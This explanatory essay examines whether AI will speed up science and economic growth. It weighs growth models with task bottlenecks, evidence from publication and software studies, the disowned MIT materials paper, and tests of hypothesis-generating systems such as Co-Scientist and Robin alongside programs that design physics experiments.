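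Jones expects the initial burst to be larger than the lasting effect, at least where progress is normally exponential, as it is for chips and income per person. Evidence that ideas get harder to find supports him. According to EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, the share of inventors in the workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020, yet productivity growth lagged.

### Why an explosion could take decades

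If machines keep taking over new tasks, the ceiling keeps rising. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti examine whether it could rise fast enough to cause a runaway. They model the whole economy as a fixed set of essential tasks, each done by people or by machines. In the model, firms automate a task when machines can do it more cheaply than people. Better machines raise output, some of the output pays for research, and the resulting ideas improve the machines further.

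Jones and Tonetti measure bottlenecks by the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which describes how far plenty of one task can make up for a shortage of another. At σ = 1, enough of one task can always compensate, but below 1, a shortage of any task limits output however plentiful the others are. They use 0.3, citing studies of a related question, how easily machines replace labour, which mostly find values between 0.3 and 0.7. They treat such figures as an upper limit for σ.

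They also point out that the share of American business income going to the owners of computers has fallen from about 4.3 percent in 2000 to 3.0 percent, even though chips hold tens of millions of times more transistors than in the 1970s. Computing became so abundant that adding more was worth little, as one would expect if other tasks were holding production back.

If AI made the tasks that produce a share s of output infinitely productive and nothing else changed, output would rise by a factor of

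(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

At σ = 0.5 this is the same formula as for a single project. Software accounts for about 2 percent of the American economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by about 2 percent, and by less if σ were lower. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports a larger example from an essay by Charles Jones, in which AI takes over all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and output rises by only 19 percent. That matches the formula at σ = 0.2. At σ = 0.5 output would double, and at 0.75 it would rise eightfold, so the result depends heavily on σ, which economists have estimated from past technologies.

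In the abstract of that essay, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones observes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. A good AI for proposing experiments would take over this decision. The weak link would then be the next step that machines couldn't do, which in a physics laboratory might be mounting the sample.

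#### Fitting the model to American history

To fit the model to the past, Jones and Tonetti need to know how many tasks machines had taken over at each date. No official statistics cover this, so they had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over. They call this measurement "heroic". By this estimate, machines did a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Each year, machines took over about 1.7 percent of the tasks that people still did.

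Combining this with official data on output, capital and labour, they estimate that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at their respective tasks. If firms had stopped giving new tasks to machines in 1950, 87 percent of productivity growth since then would not have happened. So most of the growth came from moving more tasks to machines, which then kept improving at them.

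The method is inventive but fragile. If machines took over tasks at half the rate ChatGPT estimated, their minimum advantage would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and most of the historical case for automation as the main source of growth would disappear.

#### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti then run the model forward under two assumptions. In one, AI continues the historical pattern of automation. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Jones and Tonetti call their numbers preliminary, and slides Charles Jones presented in May 2026 contain newer ones than the paper's March version.

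In the May figures, annual growth rises from 2 percent to 3 percent over more than half a century if AI continues the historical pattern. Income per person would be about 4 percent above its existing trend in 2040 and 15 percent above it in 2060. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, growth starts at 4.7 percent and reaches 13 percent by 2040. In the March figures for this faster case, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some of the essential tasks. Growth is faster in the May figures, so this would happen sooner.

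Growth accelerates because automation produces ideas and ideas produce more automation, but it accelerates slowly because output still depends on the tasks people do. In 2023, people still did 19 percent of tasks. This share halves about every forty years at the historical rate, or about every seventeen at the computer industry's rate of roughly 4 percent a year. The feedback shortens these times, but the economy still has to automate the remaining tasks before the gains from the automated ones can show.

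Growth in the very long run depends on whether machines can do the last few tasks. If people must always do 3 percent of them, growth eventually falls to about 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve, but if machines eventually do everything, growth explodes even on the historical pattern. In the March version of that scenario, the two paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years.

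The baseline case lies between these extremes, with the human share of tasks shrinking towards zero but never reaching it. One number, Φ (capital phi), measures the strength of the feedback. Growth becomes explosive if Φ is above 1, as it does when k·r is above 1 in the simpler model. The March version puts Φ at 0.95 for the historical pattern and 2.06 for the computer industry. With the population growing by 1 percent a year, a Φ of 0.95 leads eventually to steady growth of 19 percent a year, while 0.90 would lead to 9 percent and 1 would remove the limit on the growth rate. Task counts from a chatbot can hardly distinguish between these values, so the slow start is a much firmer result than the long-run growth rate.

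Jones and Tonetti therefore fit awkwardly in the middle camp. They predict a limited speed-up if some tasks always require humans, and a singularity that takes decades to become obvious if none do. In his slides, Charles Jones writes that growth could "explode — but slowly". He also thinks AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

Their estimates also changed quickly. *Past Automation and Future AI*, Balsinde's (2026) summary of a talk the two economists gave in February, reports that explosive growth might come after a delay of 75 years. By March, their paper included the computer-industry scenario, which has explosive growth within 40 years. The estimate changed because they considered what would happen if machines improved faster, a question the critics also raise.

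### Could the weak links give way sooner?

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that this model isn't specific to AI and that an economist could have written it ten years ago. In the model, a single stock of ideas improves machines at every task according to a fixed pattern. In reality, companies would have a strong incentive to direct their research at whatever was slowing them down. If thousands of AI-designed experiments were waiting for a few cryostats, anyone who could build cryostats faster would make a lot of money.

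That is a good objection, but it is weaker than it first appears. Companies had the same incentive between 1950 and 2023, so the historical rate of automation already includes their efforts to remove bottlenecks. Coey's argument therefore depends on AI making companies better at removing bottlenecks than they used to be. He suggests that AI could help scientists combine earlier work or search more efficiently among possible hypotheses, and either would change parameters that Jones and Tonetti hold constant. He admits that his evidence for this is so far anecdotal.

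Coey also points out that a model with a single stock of ideas cannot represent AI that improves AI in particular. The model of Davidson and colleagues can, but it assumes much weaker bottlenecks. Coey does not offer a model that combines AI self-improvement with stronger bottlenecks, and he concedes that extensions are far easier to suggest than to build.

The blogger behind Bayesian Investor, who heard Charles Jones speak in 2026, offers a more specific challenge. He expects economic growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest scenario. He attributes nearly all of the gap to different assumptions about when robots will be able to do general physical work as well as a typical person. He expects this around 2030, but reads Jones's slower scenario as implying the 2040s or later.

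Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people may continue to do for several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. The blogger thinks that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at any such task that growth requires. He accepts that weak links would remain, but he expects them to be constraints such as energy supply, and a shortage of human labour would no longer limit growth. He believes Jones's model would produce the blogger's forecast if it used the blogger's dates, although he has not run it.

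He is right that the historical data could miss a recent change, since they end between 2017 and 2023, before AI agents did much useful work. But his evidence for the robots is weaker than his evidence for software. He relies on a graph from the research organisation METR, which shows AI systems completing ever longer tasks, and claims that the pattern will extend to physical work. METR's tasks are mostly ones that a person would do at a computer. He also cites some demonstrations of robot dexterity and regards the remaining hardware problems as ordinary engineering. They may be, but ordinary engineering can take a long time. Charles Jones gives the example of self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than twenty years after the American defence research agency DARPA held its 2005 race for driverless vehicles.

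People disagree mainly about how soon machines will take over the last human tasks, and much less about whether bottlenecks exist. If general-purpose robots arrive early, the result is something like runaway progress within a generation, and if they arrive late, it is decades of modest acceleration.

Both forecasts concern total output, but laboratories might make discoveries several times as fast for years before there was any visible effect on national income. Conversable Economist makes the related point that the health gains from AI-assisted medical research could matter more to people than the gains in output.

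Even capable robots would solve only part of the problem for the research loop. A robot that loads a cryostat overnight spares a physicist the work and lets the laboratory run more samples, but it doesn't make each sample cool faster. Jones and Tonetti, by contrast, assume that once a machine takes over a task, its productivity at that task can keep rising indefinitely.

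## The case that science would barely speed up

In the previous section's models, laboratories turn the time AI saves into discoveries. Some critics doubt this assumption and think AI could multiply papers, proposals and analyses while science advanced at about its present pace, or slower.

### More papers without more progress

In *Could AI slow science?*, the Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2025) describe a "production-progress paradox". The number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, yet by the measures they collect, progress has been steady or slowing. In one survey, scientists rated Nobel-winning discoveries from later decades about as important as those from earlier decades. Another analysis found that about 90 percent of the winning work in 1970 had appeared in the preceding 20 years, compared with only half in 2015.

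Economists usually attribute the slowdown in science to ideas getting harder to find, which β represents in the growth equation. Kapoor and Narayanan think this explains only part of the slowdown, because new tools and new fields keep opening up easier problems. They suspect that the overproduction of papers also contributes. Scientists can read only so many papers, so when a field is flooded with them, they fall back on the ones everybody already cites and miss unfamiliar ideas. Universities also hire and promote people partly by counting papers, which makes another paper on an established topic the safe choice, and AI makes that paper easier to produce. Kapoor and Narayanan compare using AI to speed up paper production to adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth is causing the delay.

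The extreme version of this argument would put λ at zero or below in the growth equation, meaning that extra research effort would add nothing or do harm. Then r would also be zero or negative, and k·r could not rise above 1 however strong the feedback was.

The trends alone can't show which explanation is right, because a field whose problems were getting harder would also produce more papers for each breakthrough. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that all the measures have flaws. One index of "disruptive" papers, for example, doesn't count AlphaFold's paper as disruptive. They also say that the decline is much clearer relative to the money and people going into science than in total. Their essay is about how scientists were using AI in 2025, whereas Amodei and Hassabis are predicting what far more capable systems will do.

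### Errors, and wrong theories that predict well

Faster production also means more mistakes for reviewers to catch. Much of the work in a modern paper is in its code, which peer reviewers rarely examine and often can't obtain. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study of 1,800 biomedical papers whose authors had pledged to share their data and code, and 93 percent of those authors never did. They also found that even before generative AI, faulty use of machine learning had affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields. A separate review of over 400 papers on diagnosing Covid-19 with AI found no clinically useful tools.

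AI can also look for errors, and some projects already use it to check published papers. Kapoor and Narayanan think this could help a lot if journals and funders rewarded people for finding mistakes. Scientists now gain little by correcting other people's work.

Kapoor and Narayanan also worry about models that make accurate predictions from a wrong theory. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe could correct a bad prediction by adding an epicycle, a small extra circle in a planet's path. With enough epicycles, their model predicted the planets' movements about as well as the Sun-centred model, which replaced it because it was much simpler. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that machine learning will supply the equivalent of epicycles in many fields, and that researchers will keep bad theories for longer because their predictions are already good. They cite a neural network trained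 on 10 million planetary orbits that predicts orbits very well but did not learn the law of gravity.

This is a real danger for a physicist who uses AI only to fit data. It seems smaller in the research loop, at least when the AI looks for measurements for which rival explanations predict different results. QUANTA's frequency sweeps, for instance, eliminated an explanation. But if all the explanations on the list are wrong, a good choice of measurement can still leave the physicist with whichever wrong one fits best.

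### Waiting for grants and permits

Another reason for doubt is that scientists spend much of their time waiting. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, a 2026 essay on biomedical research, Blekhman writes that a successful grant application takes 12 to 18 months from submission to funding. Recruiting patients for a clinical study takes years. Breeding mice with the right genes takes many months, as do ethics approvals and the legal agreements that universities need before they can share data. After the experiment, finding willing reviewers for a paper now takes months, and revising it for a journal can take years.

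He supposes that reading papers and generating hypotheses take up 5 percent of a project. Making those steps a hundred times faster then shortens the project by slightly less than 5 percent. The twelve-month project in the previous section gained far more, partly because its twelve months left out the grant and peer review. With 15 months for a grant and, say, six for peer review, it lasts 33 months. If AI does all the desk work instantly, the project takes 28.2 months, so it runs only 1.17 times as fast, instead of 1.67.

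However, laboratories usually work on other projects while they wait. A group with several projects at different stages can finish as many each year whether a grant takes three months or fifteen, if it applies early enough. The delays Blekhman describes therefore slow each project more than they slow science as a whole.

Funding delays matter more for a singularity, where each round of research has to build on the last. If every round needed a new grant that took 15 months, there could be at most eight rounds in a decade, even if the research itself took no time. In practice, one grant pays for many measurements. The long wait comes when following up a result requires a new instrument or a different line of research, as the most interesting results often do.

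Physicists also avoid some of the delays on Blekhman's list. Experiments on superconducting wire don't need an ethics committee's approval, and physicists often read each other's results as preprints long before a journal accepts them. But they still have to apply for grants and for time on shared facilities.

Money will also shorten some of these delays. Blekhman describes Capable, a San Francisco start-up that says it can produce experimental data on an AI-designed drug in 24 hours. By his account, only one of the six parts of its system is AI. Much of the speed comes from having its own animal facility, with protocols approved in advance and veterinarians on standby. He is right that a better model alone would not have achieved this. But the company had a reason to spend the money because it expected AI to supply designs worth testing.

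### What 41 million papers show

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, a 2026 Nature study by Hao, Xu and colleagues, gives direct evidence of what has happened to scientists who use AI. It examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. It left out computer science and mathematics, where researchers often develop AI methods instead of applying them.

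Hao and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, to judge from a title and abstract whether a paper used AI. Experts then labelled 1,320 papers by hand, with three assigned to each paper. The model scored 0.875 on the F1 scale, where 1 is perfect and both false alarms and missed papers lower the score. It identified 310,957 AI papers, or 0.75 percent of the total.

The scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers a year than those who did not and received 4.84 times more citations. Junior scientists who used AI first led a project after 7.3 years on average, compared with 8.7 years for the others.

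The effect on science looks worse. Hao and colleagues used another language model to represent each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They repeatedly drew samples of 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers from each field and measured how far each sample spread from its centre. The AI papers spread 4.63 percent less. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22 percent less likely to cite one another, which suggests that people were gathering around popular results without building on each other's work. AI papers were concentrated in areas with plentiful data. If that continues, AI could speed up work on well-measured questions while poorly measured ones fall behind.

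#### How much of this did AI cause?

Scientists who adopt AI early may already be more productive or work in richer laboratories. Hao and colleagues found that the advantage remained when they compared people with similar early careers, which answers part of this objection. They acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

Hao and colleagues' analysis of careers also counts scientists as AI users if they have published at least one AI paper, which gives prolific scientists more chances to qualify. Suppose that AI did nothing for anybody's productivity and that every paper had the same 0.75 percent chance of using it. A scientist with 100 papers would have a 53 percent chance of counting as an AI user, and one with five papers would have a 4 percent chance. AI users would therefore look far more prolific even though AI had no effect. Comparing scientists with similar early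 careers reduces this problem but may not remove it.

The 4.63 percent narrowing is a difference between AI papers and other papers, so it does not show that science as a whole covers less ground than it would have without AI. When AI papers are under 1 percent of the total, they could all be on a few topics while other researchers kept working on the rest. Some of the clustering may also come from the methods, since abstracts that mention neural networks resemble each other whatever their topic.

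Most of the period Hao and colleagues studied also came before anything like the research loop. They date the era of generative AI from 2023, and their data stop in early 2025. The most common methods across all the years include support vector machines and convolutional neural networks, which sort or recognise patterns in data but do not propose experiments. Hao and colleagues describe their results for the generative AI era as preliminary but consistent with those for earlier eras. Their method would also miss a physicist who asked a chatbot what to measure next and didn't mention it in the abstract.

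The Transmitter describes a study in Science in which researchers who adopted language models posted a third to a half more papers, with the largest gains among people whose first language was not English. This benefits those researchers, but Kapoor and Narayanan argue that paper counts can rise without any more progress.

### Software as a test case

Software offers better evidence of the effect of current tools, because programmers have adopted AI faster than almost anyone and leave a record of each stage of their work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, and compared their activity over the following months. The table shows the combined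 effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer and agents that work alone.

| Stage of work | Output after adopting AI tools (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose 180 percent, but releases rose only 30 percent. (The figure for releases excludes agents that work alone, because they cannot publish releases themselves.) Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the people who still have to review the code, combine it and decide when it is ready. In their model, the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and the human work that follows is 0.25. This is close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the economy, and far below the 1 that Davidson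 and colleagues assume.

New apps have become more common in four large app marketplaces since mid-2025, but people's total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four. Either many of the extra apps are not very good or people take time to find the good ones, and the data can't show which.

The study wasn't randomised, but its checks are fairly convincing. People tend to start using a new tool when they are about to do a lot of work, so Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two tools without AI. One had no lasting effect on commits, and the other raised them by about 23 percent, compared with 109 percent for the agents that work alongside programmers.

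In physics, a model's proposed experiments correspond to the code, and the measurement corresponds to the review. Testing is probably slower in physics, since a programmer can test a change in minutes and undo it if it fails, while a physicist may have to wait weeks for a cryostat. If five-sixths of the gain disappears between writing code and releasing software, the loss between proposing an experiment and confirming a discovery is probably even larger.

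But releases, like papers, are a crude unit. A release with twice as many improvements still counts once, as does an experiment that saves a laboratory from running ten bad ones. Demirer and colleagues have little information about quality and warn that their estimates may not apply outside software. Their results also cover only about the first seven months after adoption, when the effect on releases was gradually growing. The effect of one coding tool on commits rose sharply when a better model came out. The study is therefore good evidence that the link was weak in 2025 and 2026, but much weaker evidence that it will stay that way.

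A 30 percent gain in finished work would be worth having in physics, but it would fall well short of what most people mean by a transformation.

### The laboratory trial that MIT disowned

The obvious way to settle the matter would be to give AI to some scientists but not others and count their discoveries. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an economics PhD student at MIT, posted a paper that claimed to report such a trial, with 1,018 researchers at a large American company. According to *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, a blog post by someone with a background in materials science, the paper reported that researchers with AI discovered 44 percent more materials, filed 39 percent more patents and developed 17 percent more product prototypes. Two of MIT's best-known economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised the paper in the press.

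Acemoglu and Autor later took concerns about the research to MIT. In May 2025, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It asked for the paper to be withdrawn, and Acemoglu and Autor said that nobody should rely on its findings. MIT did not publish its review, citing student privacy laws, and said that the author had left.

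The blog post lists several things that a materials scientist might have noticed earlier. Few companies have as many people looking for new materials as the one in the paper, or spread them so evenly across metals, polymers and other types. The paper measured how new a material was by comparing the positions of its atoms with those in known materials, and put very different types of material on one scale, which makes little sense. Almost every result was also remarkably clean.

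The figures are not evidence for either side, though both optimists and those who think weak links limit progress could be tempted to cite them. The claimed gains shrink from 44 percent for materials to 17 percent for prototypes, just as gains in software shrink on the way to a release. Any forecast that used these figures to estimate how much AI speeds up research needs another source, and a genuine trial of that size would still be very useful.

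### Why the gains might come late

Many technologies have looked disappointing at this stage. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The gains arrived in the late 1990s. Blekhman cites this history and expects something similar in science. But he points out that companies had to reorganise their work around what computers did well before they saw the gains.

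Blekhman suggests that scientific institutions decide on grants within four weeks and publish papers within two weeks of submission, which he thinks would save far more time than faster data analysis. Kapoor and Narayanan see a possible benefit even in the flood of papers. If AI makes papers almost effortless to produce, universities may have to stop using them to judge researchers.

The usual measures would also be slow to show an improvement. A discovery made this year may not win a Nobel Prize until the 2040s, and citations accumulate only as other researchers publish papers. An acceleration that began in 2025 could therefore be missing from nearly all the statistics that Kapoor and Narayanan cite.

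This is a good reason not to conclude that AI has failed, but it offers less support for a runaway acceleration. The computer boom raised American productivity growth for about a decade, then growth slowed again, as it would after a one-time jump. Faster grants and reviews would probably have a similar effect, because an institution can remove a given delay only once.

Universities may also be slow to change. Coey's point that companies will pay to remove bottlenecks applies much less to journals and ethics committees, which don't lose customers when they take six months to answer. It does apply to chip makers, and chips are a likelier route from physics to better AI than most academic research. A chip maker can use a promising new material without a journal's approval, though it still has to make the chip and test it.

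## How good are the experiments that AI proposes?

Grants, permits and equipment limit how many experiments a laboratory can run. Choosing better experiments can still lead to more discoveries by raising the laboratory's hit rate, the share of tested hypotheses that turn out to be right.

Suppose a laboratory tests 100 hypotheses a year and 5 percent of them are right, so it makes five discoveries. If an AI tool proposes better hypotheses and the hit rate rises to 20 percent, the laboratory makes four times as many discoveries from the same 100 tests, with the same staff and cryostats.

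No hit rate can exceed 100 percent, so a laboratory that starts at 5 percent can gain at most a factor of twenty, and one that starts at 20 percent can gain at most a factor of five. Once the hit rate reaches 100 percent, a better model can't raise it, and its contribution to the feedback strength k falls to zero, just as the contribution from faster desk work does once desk work takes no time. Better proposals could therefore cause a large jump in the pace of discovery, but a rising hit rate can't sustain an acceleration. For the acceleration to continue, the discoveries themselves would have to keep getting more valuable, and their value has no such ceiling.

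A laboratory can also raise its hit rate by asking easier questions. If it makes four times as many discoveries and each is worth a quarter as much, it has gained nothing. Information theory gives a rough way to see the problem. If a physicist thinks a hypothesis has a probability p of being right, a test that settles the matter gives her on average

−p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. That is 0.29 bits at 5 percent, 0.72 at 20 percent and a full bit at 50 percent. At 95 percent it is back to 0.29, and at 100 percent it is zero, because she already knew the answer. The formula ignores how much the answer matters, but it does explain why a very high hit rate can be a bad sign.

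### How Co-Scientist chooses a hypothesis

Google's Co-Scientist, described in *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025), is the best-known system for proposing hypotheses. It consists of several agents that run on the same language model, originally Gemini 2.0.

A scientist first writes a research goal in ordinary language, with any limits on what the laboratory can do. A generation agent searches the literature and drafts hypotheses, partly by simulating debates between experts. A second agent then criticises each draft as a peer reviewer would. It quickly discards obvious failures, checks the rest against published work, and breaks each hypothesis into its assumptions and judges them separately.

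The remaining hypotheses enter a tournament scored with the Elo rating system from chess, each starting with 1,200 points. The ranking agent compares two hypotheses at a time, usually by simulating a debate if they are near the top, and picks a winner. The winner gains points and the loser drops. Under the standard Elo formula, a hypothesis rated 400 points above its rival should win about 91 percent of the time.

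Another agent revises the leading ideas by combining them, simplifying them or filling gaps in their reasoning. The revised versions have to compete with the originals, so a bad revision does not replace a good idea. Finally, an agent summarises recurring criticisms and adds them to the other agents' instructions for the next round.

Gottweis and colleagues call this a self-improving loop. The hypotheses may improve during a run, but the underlying model stays the same, so the loop is not the kind of self-improvement that could lead to a singularity.

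A high rating means only that a language model preferred one hypothesis to others. To test whether the ratings reflect accuracy, Gottweis and colleagues gave the system difficult multiple-choice science questions with known answers. Higher-rated answers were more often correct, and the top-rated answer was correct 78.4 percent of the time. On 203 open research questions, which have no known answers, the ratings rose as the system used more computing time, but the system was rating its own hypotheses.

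Human experts were much less impressed. They ranked the output of Co-Scientist and three ordinary language models from 1 (best) to 4 on 11 research goals that the experts had set themselves. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, at 2.36, but ranking the four at random would have given each an average of 2.5.

### The bacteria that borrow tails

Co-Scientist's most famous success concerns a problem that José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, had already solved. He studies cf-PICIs, pieces of DNA that move between bacteria and can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. They travel rather like the viruses that infect bacteria. Such a virus has a head, which holds its DNA, and a tail, which determines which bacteria it can enter. Cf-PICIs make their own heads but no tails, and identical cf-PICIs had turned up in different species of bacteria.

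Penadés's group had found by experiment, but not yet published, that cf-PICIs take tails from a variety of viruses and that each kind of tail lets them into different bacteria. In 2024 the group asked Co-Scientist how cf-PICIs get into different bacteria, and within two days it returned five ranked explanations. The first was the same as the group's own. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), Penadés was so surprised that he emailed Google to ask whether it had had access to his computer, which it had not.

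However, much of the answer was already in print. Gottweis and colleagues say that the researchers gave Co-Scientist a page of background and two papers, one of which described the original discovery of cf-PICIs. That 2023 paper had already reported that cf-PICIs spread by taking tails from viruses, though the group then thought they could take them only from viruses infecting the same cell. According to Imperial College London's *‘Microbial piracy’ uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections*, the later discovery was that cf-PICIs can use tails from unrelated viruses, including different species.

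So Co-Scientist had to go one step beyond a paper it had been given. It may even have had an advantage over the researchers, because it was not working from their belief that the tails had to come from the same cell. Penadés has said that all the pieces were already published and the system put them together. In Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025), Maria Liakata, a specialist in language processing at Queen Mary University of London, said she was not surprised that an AI could create new knowledge by combining existing information, and she considered the study more of a showcase.

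This sort of recombination can be very useful. Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, argue that perhaps the overwhelming majority of research papers extend or combine existing ideas, and that AI is superb at this. They think people are still needed to notice when a field is asking the wrong question. In the Penadés test, people supplied the question, which was why cf-PICIs spread so widely when their relatives do not. It was a good question, and it already pointed towards how cf-PICIs differ from their relatives.

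Comparing Co-Scientist's two days with the group's decade is also misleading. During that decade, the group discovered the cf-PICIs, which led to one of the papers that Co-Scientist read, and did the experiments that proved the explanation. Google DeepMind suggests that having the idea at the start would have saved the team years. It might have spared them some wrong turns, but Co-Scientist could not have drawn on the 2023 paper then, because the work behind it had not been done.

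Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025) also report in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* that some of the other four explanations led to new lines of research in their laboratories. That is arguably more interesting than the match, because nobody knew the answers beforehand.

### Counting the hits

To measure how often an AI's proposals work, researchers have to test several whose results aren't already known. Google's collaborators did this on a small scale with drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and for liver fibrosis, scarring that can lead to liver failure.

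In the liver study, Co-Scientist proposed epigenetic targets, which are parts of the cell's machinery for switching genes on and off. Experts chose three of its fifteen top-ranked hypotheses to test on organoids, tiny pieces of lab-grown human liver tissue. Drugs aimed at two of the three targets reduced scarring without poisoning the cells. Gary Peltz of Stanford University, who ran the study, had picked two candidates from his own reading of the literature, and neither worked.

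| Source of the candidates | Pool that experts chose from | Tested | Worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist, leukaemia drugs with some earlier evidence | 30 | 5 | 3 |
| Co-Scientist, leukaemia drugs with no earlier evidence | A ranked list | 3 | 1 |
| Co-Scientist, liver fibrosis | 15 | 3 | 2 |
| Peltz, liver fibrosis | His own reading | 2 | 0 |

Six of Co-Scientist's eleven candidates worked in tests on cells and organoids, but many drugs that work in a dish fail in patients. Gottweis and colleagues treat these tests as a checkpoint before animal and clinical studies. KIRA6, the one successful leukaemia drug with no earlier evidence, was very potent against one line of cancer cells, but two other lines needed doses about 40 and 60 times higher.

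The comparison with Peltz is very weak evidence. If two of the five liver candidates would have worked no matter who picked them, both would fall among the AI's three 30 percent of the time by chance alone. A laboratory would have to test about 75 proposals from each source to reliably distinguish a hit rate of 20 percent from one of 5 percent by the usual statistical standards. Testing that many would take considerable money and laboratory time.

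Experts chose which of Co-Scientist's proposals to test, so the results also partly reflect their judgment. The experiments do not measure Co-Scientist's own hit rate, which is how often its top-ranked proposals would succeed without that filtering. A fair comparison with human proposals would let experts filter those too.

Two problems could keep the hit rate down. Scientists rarely publish failed experiments, so Co-Scientist may propose something that specialists already know doesn't work. Google DeepMind also describes a tension between accuracy and originality. An agent makes more mistakes when it is tuned for originality. Tuning it for caution would raise its hit rate by making its questions easier, because it would stay closer to what people already know.

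### Robin and the next experiment

On 19 May 2026, Nature published papers on Co-Scientist and on Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse. Robin comes closer to covering the full research loop. It uses two agents, Crow and Falcon, to search the literature, according to Clinical Laboratory International. Another agent analyses laboratory data, so Robin can use one experiment's results to propose the next.

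FutureHouse applied Robin to dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. According to Nature Asia (2026), Robin suggested a process in retinal cells that a treatment might target, and a drug that nobody had proposed for the disease. It then proposed follow-up studies of how the drug worked, which pointed to new possible targets. The drug still needs preclinical and clinical testing.

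Robin's follow-up studies matter more here than the drug. One good suggestion can come from a lucky combination of papers, but a research loop has to keep producing good suggestions from results not yet published. Robin did this for a round or so, using o4-mini and Claude 3.7, which were already old when the paper came out. Like the Co-Scientist tests, this was a demonstration on a chosen problem, so it does not show how often the system's suggestions succeed.

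### Programs that design physics experiments

Physics has a longer record of AI-designed experiments, and much of it doesn't involve language models. Most of the programs are search algorithms that simulate many arrangements of equipment and keep the best.

*When AI meets quantum information* (2026) explains why experiments on single photons suit this method. The experiments use a short list of components, such as mirrors, beam splitters and holograms, and physicists know exactly what each one does to the light. The program chooses some components and a layout, calculates the light that would emerge, and compares it with the light the physicists want. Then it changes the arrangement and tries again.

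Designing an experiment is hard because its components can be arranged in so many ways. With ten kinds of component and twelve places to put them, there are a trillion possible arrangements, and a program that simulated a thousand per second would need about 32 years to try them all. Melvin, the program that Mario Krenn left running overnight, showed that a computer could still find a usable design. A later program learned from its successes and found complex states more efficiently than random search. Another, called Klaus, treats part of the design problem as a logic puzzle and can find the smallest arrangement that works.

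Krenn has since worked on a program called Urania with the team behind LIGO, the observatory that detects gravitational waves. *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events*, from the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light, describes how Urania designs new detectors. These instruments split a laser beam, send the parts along different paths and recombine them, so that a passing gravitational wave slightly changes the resulting light. Krenn's partners included the Caltech physicist Rana Adhikari and his team. Quanta Magazine reports that they gave the software all the components it could combine into a detector of any complexity.

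A program can search layouts like these by adjusting numbers. A mirror that reflects no light has the same effect as no mirror, so raising its reflectivity above zero adds a mirror to the design. The program can then improve the whole layout in small steps, without starting again whenever it adds or removes a part.

Better designs could speed up physics even though the natural processes being studied would take as long as before. A detector that could sense gravitational waves from 10 percent farther away in every direction would cover a third more space, so it would find roughly a third more events each year. This would get around one of the limits in the argument that the speed-up is bounded, although someone would have to build the detector first.

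#### Which designs have physicists built?

A review published in Nature on 2 September 2026 assessed the use of AI to propose physics experiments. The University of Vienna's *Artificial Intelligence Suggests New Physics Experiments* gives "a clear yes" to the question of whether AI can develop new ideas for experiments. Techno-Science reports that the review covers quantum optics, particle detectors, antennas for detecting neutrinos, and gravitational-wave detectors. In several studies, the programs' designs matched or beat those of specialists, and physicists later built some of them.

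The clearest examples that have been built are tabletop experiments in quantum optics, including Melvin's design. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) mentions others from Krenn's work that people initially dismissed as impossible and later validated. The new gravitational-wave detectors exist only in simulation. "Beat" therefore often means that a design scored higher in a computer model, and it may perform worse on real equipment. According to Techno-Science, an excellent design is of little use if nobody can manufacture it or if small imperfections ruin it.

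Even so, this is some of the best evidence that machines can propose good experiments. The simulations rest on well-tested laws, so they can eliminate most bad designs before anyone spends money on equipment. But a physicist decides what to measure and how to score a design, and the programs only find a way to measure it. They don't choose, for example, which of three explanations of a strange material to test.

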